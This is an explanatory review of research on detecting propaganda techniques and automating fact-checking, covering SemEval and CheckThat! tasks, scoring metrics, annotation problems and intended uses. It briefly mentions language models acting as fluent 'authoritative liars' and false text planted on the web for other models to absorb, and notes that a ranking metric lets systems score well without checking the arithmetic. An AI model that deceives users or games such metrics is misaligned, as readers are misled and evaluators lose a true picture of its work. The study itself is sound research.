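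In 2025 the focus shifted from persuasion techniques to narratives. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud et al., 2025), which Nakov again co-organised, used news in five languages about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Systems had to classify the narratives in an article, write a short explanation of the dominant one, and identify the roles that people and organisations play in the article. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), a competitor's paper, lists the main roles as protagonist, antagonist and innocent. *PolyNarrative* (Nikolaidis et al., 2025), a related dataset, has narrative labels for each paragraph.

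Researchers also still mark exact spans. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) describes a corpus of Indian news with 3,922 marked spans and 20 techniques. The researchers trained nine annotators in rounds and checked their agreement after each round.

### Language models and trained classifiers

Recent language models can attempt the task from written definitions, without training on labelled articles. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) tested whether several models could detect six broad persuasion strategies in single sentences, and describes the results as moderate and similar across languages. *When Agents Persuade* still used trained classifiers, with one RoBERTa model for each of six techniques.

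Neither result shows which approach is better. The scores can't be compared directly, because finding six strategies in Slavic sentences is too different a task from naming 14 techniques in English fragments, and newer models may well do better. Even a test on the same articles would somewhat favour the trained classifier, because it can learn an annotation team's habits, such as how much of a sentence to mark. When annotators agree as little as they did in 2019, part of the classifier's lead could come from reproducing those habits rather than from detecting propaganda better.

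### The weight of common techniques

Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 2019 corpus, and later datasets are also uneven. According to *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* (2023), loaded language accounts for 22% of the technique labels in the 2023 SemEval data and doubt for 15.6%. The corpus of mixed-language posts has 693 instances of loaded language and four of bandwagon.

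The official measure in 2020 and 2021 was micro-F1, which pools all the decisions before computing F1, so common techniques count for more. In 2020 the winner of technique classification scored 78.27% on loaded language and 75.80% on name calling, but 8.33% on the class that combines bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum.

The choice of measure also changed the ranking. In the 2021 subtask on whole memes, the team LT3-UGent had the second-best macro-F1 of 15 teams, 0.264, but finished fourteenth because teams were ranked by micro-F1. Its micro-F1 was 0.332, below the 0.354 of a baseline that labels every meme "smears". The team in ninth place had a macro-F1 of 0.084.

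The organisers published both measures, so anyone can see the problem. Merging rare classes was reasonable because there were so few examples. Micro-F1 is also defensible if the aim is to find as many instances as possible. It is less suitable for a tool meant to help readers, who can probably notice an insult themselves but may need help recognising a straw man.

### Technique, intent and falsehood

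A more basic objection is that finding a technique doesn't establish that a text is propaganda. Da San Martino and colleagues adopted a 1938 definition of propaganda that requires the expression to be "deliberately designed to influence" others towards predetermined ends. But the annotators had only the article, which rarely shows why it was written, and they were instructed to look for techniques and ignore the message. The labels therefore record persuasion techniques but not the intent that the definition requires.

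The 2020 paper's examples show how broadly the techniques apply. The paper illustrates repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream", and name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". Its example of a slogan is a sentence reporting that Donald Trump tweeted "BUILD THE WALL!" A reporter can hardly cover that tweet without printing the slogan, and the annotation records only the technique and its position, not whose words they are.

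Researchers working on other datasets have met the same difficulty. *HQP* (2023), which covers social media posts labelled as propaganda or not, lists "Putin Says Russia 'Has Not Lost Anything'" among the posts on which annotators disagreed. The post could be Russian messaging or an ordinary headline about that messaging. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) discusses a text that uses rhetorical devices associated with propaganda but shows no clear intent to manipulate. It recommends adding fact-checking to separate persuasive rhetoric from disinformation.

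Falsehood is separate from both technique and intent. A charity's frightening description of a famine may be accurate, and an article with no marked technique may be invented. Under the rules, annotators should need only the text, but they can't identify some techniques without knowing the facts. The 2020 paper's example of minimisation is Trump's statement that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low", and an annotator has to know how high the risk was to call that minimisation.

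The organisers conceded much of this early on. In the 2020 paper, they warned that systems may detect propaganda falsely and should tell users that "not everything that appears to be propaganda actually is". From 2021 the tasks used the term "persuasion techniques", and SemEval's *Call for Participation* for 2023 described the aim as understanding "what makes a text persuasive". The new name fits the labels better, since persuasion can be honest. The definitions changed less, and in 2021 the one for name calling still referred to "the object of the propaganda campaign".

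They also reply that they want the systems to teach readers to spot techniques for themselves, and Dimitrov and colleagues warn that people could misuse the meme data to moderate content unfairly unless humans intervene. Labels like these are better suited to teaching than to removing content, because a reader can look at a highlighted phrase and disagree. But teaching still requires reasonably good highlights, and the 2020 winner's precision in finding spans was only 55.76%.

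The benefit to readers may also fade. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to find and explain the 14 techniques in the 2020 list. The tool's protection was short-lived, and the researchers concluded that readers need more than a single session.

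## Checking claims and the limits of automation

Someone has to check whether a particular statement is true, because neither an outlet's rating nor a marked technique settles that. CheckThat! divides this work into five steps. As Struß and colleagues describe them, a fact-checker decides whether a claim is worth checking (its check-worthiness), looks for an earlier fact-check of it, gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and writes an article explaining the verdict.

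For example, one claim in the lab's 2025 data is that discretionary spending, the part of the US federal budget that Congress sets each year, rose by about 20% in two years, or by more than 80% with the economic stimulus included.

### From claim to verdict

A budget claim is an obvious candidate for checking, because official records can confirm or contradict its figures. Many statements are less clear-cut. In 2018, the first edition of CheckThat! had systems rank sentences from political debates by how much they deserved a fact-checker's attention. Gold labels for such a task can only record what some newsroom or annotator thought worth checking.

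The next step is to check whether a claim has already been fact-checked, since false claims keep coming back in new words. In 2020 Shaden Shaar, Nakov and colleagues treated this as a search problem, in which a system should find the existing fact-checks that cover a new claim and rank them first. This is probably the easiest step to automate safely, because a person still gives the verdict. But an old fact-check may no longer apply, even if its wording is nearly identical. "In two years", for example, means different years each time a politician repeats the budget claim.

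The 2025 task on numerical claims tested evidence retrieval and verdicts together. Nakov did not co-write its overview. In *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*, Venktesh V, Setty and colleagues (2025) describe splitting each claim into yes/no questions. For the budget claim, these include whether spending rose in the past two years and whether the increase excludes the stimulus. They sent the claim and the questions to search engines, left out fact-checking websites so that systems couldn't just find the verdict, and pooled the results. Teams received the top 100 keyword matches for each claim and could reorder them or search the pool themselves. They then labelled the claim true, false or conflicting. The Arabic data had no conflicting claims.

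The table gives the macro-F1 of the two best teams in each language. The "always false" column follows from the number of claims in each class.

| Language | Always "false" | Second team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.57 | 55.70 | 59.54 |
| Spanish | 30.67 | 35.95 | 50.34 |
| Arabic | 36.41 | 63.52 | 96.15 |

The LIS team won in all three languages with the same system. In English it was the only team to beat the organisers' earlier baseline, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The last-placed English team scored 25.57, the same as a system that labels every claim false. The organisers attribute the high Arabic score partly to the missing third class, but the runner-up had the same two classes and finished more than 30 points behind. The organisers also credit LIS's better evidence retrieval and its fine-tuned language model.

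Conflicting claims are the hardest to classify. The budget claim could easily be one, if both percentages are correct but the comparison misleads. In the 2026 edition, Sinha and Shrestha's main system reached an F1 of 88.77 on false English claims and 72.42 on true ones, but only 12.74 on conflicting ones. Their simpler system, which relies on word counts and matching numbers, reached 18.02 on conflicting claims. They report a macro-F1 of 58.98 for the main system and 58.78 for the simpler one, but the main system's three class scores average 57.98. One of its figures must therefore be wrong, so it's unclear which system gave better verdicts.

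Systems in the 2026 task ranked 20 reasoning chains for each claim. The ranking was meant to assess the quality of the reasoning, but a chain counted as relevant if it led to the correct verdict. A chain that miscalculated the stimulus and reached the right verdict by luck would therefore count as good. Sinha and Shrestha used the same criterion to train their systems. By their description, the main one reads only the claim and each chain's verdict, so it can do well without looking at any arithmetic.

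### Scoring a finished article

The last step is Nakov's article-writing task, whose official score is the mean of entailment (agreement with the expert's article), citation recall, citation precision and evidence coverage. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scoring program works. For entailment, it splits both articles into short chunks, finds each chunk's best-supported match in the other article, and averages the results. Citation recall is the share of cited sentences that their sources support, and precision also requires every source cited for a sentence to be necessary.

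Galat and Rizoiu reproduce the official results, of which these are a selection.

| Entry | Entailment | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1st) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2nd) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| DS@GT (3rd) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| UCPH RMT (5th) | 0.364 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.993 | 0.419 |
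| SourceMinds (8th) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

Ten of the eleven teams beat the baseline overall, but seven, including the winner, scored below it on entailment. The team with the highest entailment came fifth. Most of the progress was therefore in citing sources. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that Outsider left out citations that the scoring program would probably have rejected, which would explain its high precision and modest coverage, but they didn't test this.

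Entailment isn't a reliable measure of reasoning either. According to Galat and Rizoiu, text that reads like the expert's article scores higher, whether or not the content agrees. Hasan and colleagues attribute their own low score to a failure to reproduce the expert's argument. Both could be right, but the score alone can't distinguish a difference in style from a difference in argument.

### Nakov on replacing and assisting fact-checkers

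Nakov has worked both on fully automating fact-checking and on helping human fact-checkers. In 2017 he co-wrote *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources*, with Georgi Karadzhov as first author. In 2021 he was first author of *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, with David Corney of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact as second author.

Michael Schlichtkrull, who later proposed media background checks, cites the 2021 survey as one of two recent attempts to connect the research with its users. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) reports that a program that predicts verdicts is of little use to fact-checking organisations unless they also get help monitoring the media, spotting claims and finding evidence. Fact-checkers also doubted that a score for how true a claim is would be useful.

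Nakov sounded more ambitious a year later in MBZUAI's *On a mission to end fake news* (2022), where he compared false news to spam, which filters now mostly catch before anyone sees it. "My goal is to do the same with fake news," he said, adding that fake news wouldn't disappear but could become "largely irrelevant".

The comparison with spam is limited because people mostly agree on what spam is and can check the spam folder for mistakes. A political claim may be half true, and a platform that hides it takes the decision away from the reader. In the same article, Nakov called "fake news" a misleading term because the real problem is that people use news as a weapon. This weakens the comparison further, since a filter would have to recognise harm and intent as well as falsehood. But MBZUAI's article attributes the decline of spam partly to users' awareness, so the comparison doesn't have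 to mean filtering alone.

Nakov's group then had the output of language models to check as well. In his talk *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, Nakov (2025) summarised a 2024 paper of the same name that he had co-written. The threats it describes include fluent "authoritative liars", fake user profiles and false text planted on the web for other models to absorb. Fact-checking is one of its eight remedies, alongside regulation, teaching people about AI and checking where content comes from.

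Several of the tools Nakov presented check a language model's output. One splits an answer into individual claims, sets aside opinions, retrieves evidence to check the remaining claims, and rewrites the answer. Full automation makes more sense here than in politics, because nobody can check every chatbot answer by hand and the correction goes to the person who asked. Nakov also presented his group's finding that fake news detectors are biased against machine-written text. They tend to mark machine-written true news as fake and human-written false news as true. These detectors rely on style, which is a poor guide to truth once honest writers also use language models.

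Nakov's position therefore doesn't seem to have moved steadily from full automation to assistance. Fact-checkers have taken part in the work on assistance throughout, and Corney also co-wrote the 2024 paper and the study behind the article-writing task.

### When nobody has published the counter-evidence

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Max Glockner, Yufang Hou and Iryna Gurevych raised a basic objection to the field's datasets in general. As Schlichtkrull and colleagues summarise it, many of these datasets rest on unrealistic assumptions about what information a system will have when people use it.

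Most systems try to refute a claim by finding a document that contradicts it. In FEVER, the competition based on Wikipedia, such a document usually exists because annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences. But if somebody invents a story about this morning's cabinet meeting, no earlier document contradicts it, and the first one that does may be the fact-check itself. A dataset compiled months later can include that fact-check, or news stories based on it, so a system may score well by using evidence that wasn't available when the claim began to spread.

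Human fact-checkers often trace a claim to its source instead, then judge the source's quality and check whether the claim reports it correctly. Struß and colleagues cite Glockner's paper for this point and use it to justify a 2026 task on scientific claims. Systems are given a post that mentions a study without linking to it, such as a "Stanford study" on vaccines, and have to find the study in a pool of papers. The English training data has 15,699 pairs of posts and studies. The lab Nakov co-founded has thus acted on part of the criticism, but somebody still has to judge the study's quality and compare it with the post.

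The objection also applies to other CheckThat! tasks. The organisers of the numerical task excluded fact-checking websites, which removes the most direct leak, but they describe no cut-off date, so the evidence could still include a later news story that repeats a fact-checker's findings. In the article-writing task, the evidence consists of the documents that the human expert listed, so a person has already done the search, including any part that no program could have done that day.

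The budget claim is easier to check because the government publishes the figures. The objection is weakest for claims about published statistics and strongest for those about breaking news, private conversations and invented events.

### Who is supposed to use the result

Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied what researchers want their systems to be used for. They took the 100 most-cited papers from a list on automated fact-checking and related tasks. Two of the team labelled the purpose, or purposes, the method and the intended user stated in each paper's introduction. Their agreement on the overall purpose was substantial (Krippendorff's α = 0.76).

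They found that 56% of the papers were vague about how their systems would be used. About 31% proposed to identify misinformation without saying what would happen to it afterwards, 19% opposed misinformation without describing any use, and 14% left open whether the system would replace fact-checkers or help them. The clearer aims included fully automating fact-checking, in 22% of papers, and assisting journalists or citizens who write fact-checks, in 18%.

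Even when papers had a clear aim, their methods often didn't suit it. Of the papers seeking to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval. A classifier can label the budget claim "false", but a fact-checker has to find the figures, decide which to trust and explain the choice to readers. Only 18% of the clear accounts of how a system would be used cited earlier work on whether the approach would help, and none of the vague ones did.

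The criticism covers the whole field, including the critics' own work. Their example of vague opposition to misinformation is the FEVER paper, which one of them, Andreas Vlachos, co-wrote. The critics read only introductions and, where something was missing, abstracts, so they may have missed uses described later in a paper. Other people may still find a use for a system whose paper has a vague introduction, but the system is hard to evaluate because a tool for journalists and a tool that removes posts need different tests.

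A follow-up suggests that the aims have changed. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) analysed 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 7.8% aimed at full automation, down from 22.0% in the earlier sample, while 27.5% aimed to assist fact-checkers, up from 18.0%. The share proposing to generate justifications for verdicts rose from 9.0% to 21.6%. Vague accounts of how the work would be used also became more common.

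These numbers are less reliable than the earlier ones. People labelled the first sample, but a program built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the second, and in tests its F1 was about 50% for papers aiming at full automation and 57% for those aiming to assist fact-checkers. The first sample also consisted of highly cited papers, which tend to be older. The exact size of the move away from full automation is therefore uncertain, but the move is probably real, since the share of papers proposing to take over fact-checkers' work also fell, from 24.0% to 3.9%.

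### What stronger models change

The low scores on numerical claims are weak evidence of what automation can do now. LIS fine-tuned a model with 24 billion parameters, and Sinha and Shrestha's best system used one with 7 billion. The 2025 organisers concluded that the task was "far from being solved", and that was fair for the systems they had seen. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics and at searching for information. Given the budget claim, one of them would probably find the right tables and calculate the percentages correctly.

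Even if both percentages are correct, two careful fact-checkers can disagree on whether the claim is true or misleading, because that depends on whether a one-off stimulus belongs in the comparison. Fact-checkers also use different rating scales. Truong and Tian counted 23 different verdict labels in a sample of 200 claims from the article-writing data, and the dataset reduces these labels to three. A stronger model may predict more accurately which label a given organisation would choose, but that won't settle whether the organisation chose well.

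Better search also can't find evidence that nobody has published, so somebody has to ask a ministry for its figures or persuade a witness to talk. A model may help by flagging a claim that has no traceable source, which is a good reason for suspicion but doesn't refute the claim.

Check-worthiness raises a similar problem. A newsroom with time for three checks a day has to weigh how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do and whom the newsroom checked last week. A model can learn to imitate those choices. If the newsroom has been checking one party more closely than its claims deserve, the model will probably do the same, and its score will rise as it gets better at imitating the newsroom.

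However accurate a verdict is, its effect also depends on what the platform does with it. Among the accounts of automated moderation that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found, half proposed removing false items directly. They doubt that this works, because removal can push a message to other platforms or draw attention to it. Platforms can also change their policies quickly. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme with outside organisations in the United States and adopt Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections. Until then, a professional's verdict had led Meta to label a post and show it to fewer people. Under the new system, a note appears only if users with differing views find it helpful. A model's correct verdict on the budget claim could therefore go unseen.

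Schlichtkrull and colleagues had already urged researchers to design for users besides professional journalists, citing studies in which community fact-checking was a workable alternative. A tool for note-writers would need to help them find sources and explain those sources in a few sentences that political opponents would accept. None of the CheckThat! tasks described here measures whether a tool can do this.

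### Whether a generated article helps a fact-checker

In the 2026 task, a person chooses the claim, gathers the evidence and reaches the verdict before a system writes the whole article, so this is not a return to full automation. Struß and colleagues point out that writing takes fact-checkers a lot of time. A draft that an editor corrects would fit the aim of assisting people quite well.

In the study behind the task, Dhruv Sahnan, Nakov and colleagues built QRAFT, in which one language-model agent plans the article, another writes it and a third questions and revises the draft. QRAFT beat several other systems on automatic measures, but professional fact-checkers preferred articles written by people. According to Hasan and colleagues, the experts found that such systems present relevant, correctly sourced facts but fail to build the argument that connects those facts to the verdict. QRAFT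 ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, so current models may do better.

Giving the system the verdict in advance creates another risk. Truong and Tian deliberately had their model write towards the known conclusion. If the fact-checker has made a mistake, such a system will defend it fluently. Hasan and colleagues instead told their model to report any conflict between the evidence and the verdict. A fact-checker would want an assistant to do this, but the official score does not reward it, and an article that disagrees with the expert's article may well lose points on entailment.

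Rewarding evidence coverage may also encourage systems to pile up sources. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that readers can mistake many sources for strong support, even when the sources all repeat one another. Citation precision and recall are closer to what fact-checkers need. Hasan and colleagues cite *Show Me the Work* (2025), by Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and Isabelle Augenstein, for the finding that fact-checkers want explanations they can inspect and trace to the evidence. By that standard the winning system is promising but unfinished, because about a third of its cited sentences failed the automatic check and an editor wouldn't know in advance which ones.

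Whether such a draft saves time depends on how long the editor takes to find and fix its faults. The official measures don't include editing time. Organisers could test whether drafts help by having fact-checkers write some articles from scratch and others from drafts, then comparing the hours spent and the errors left in the published text.
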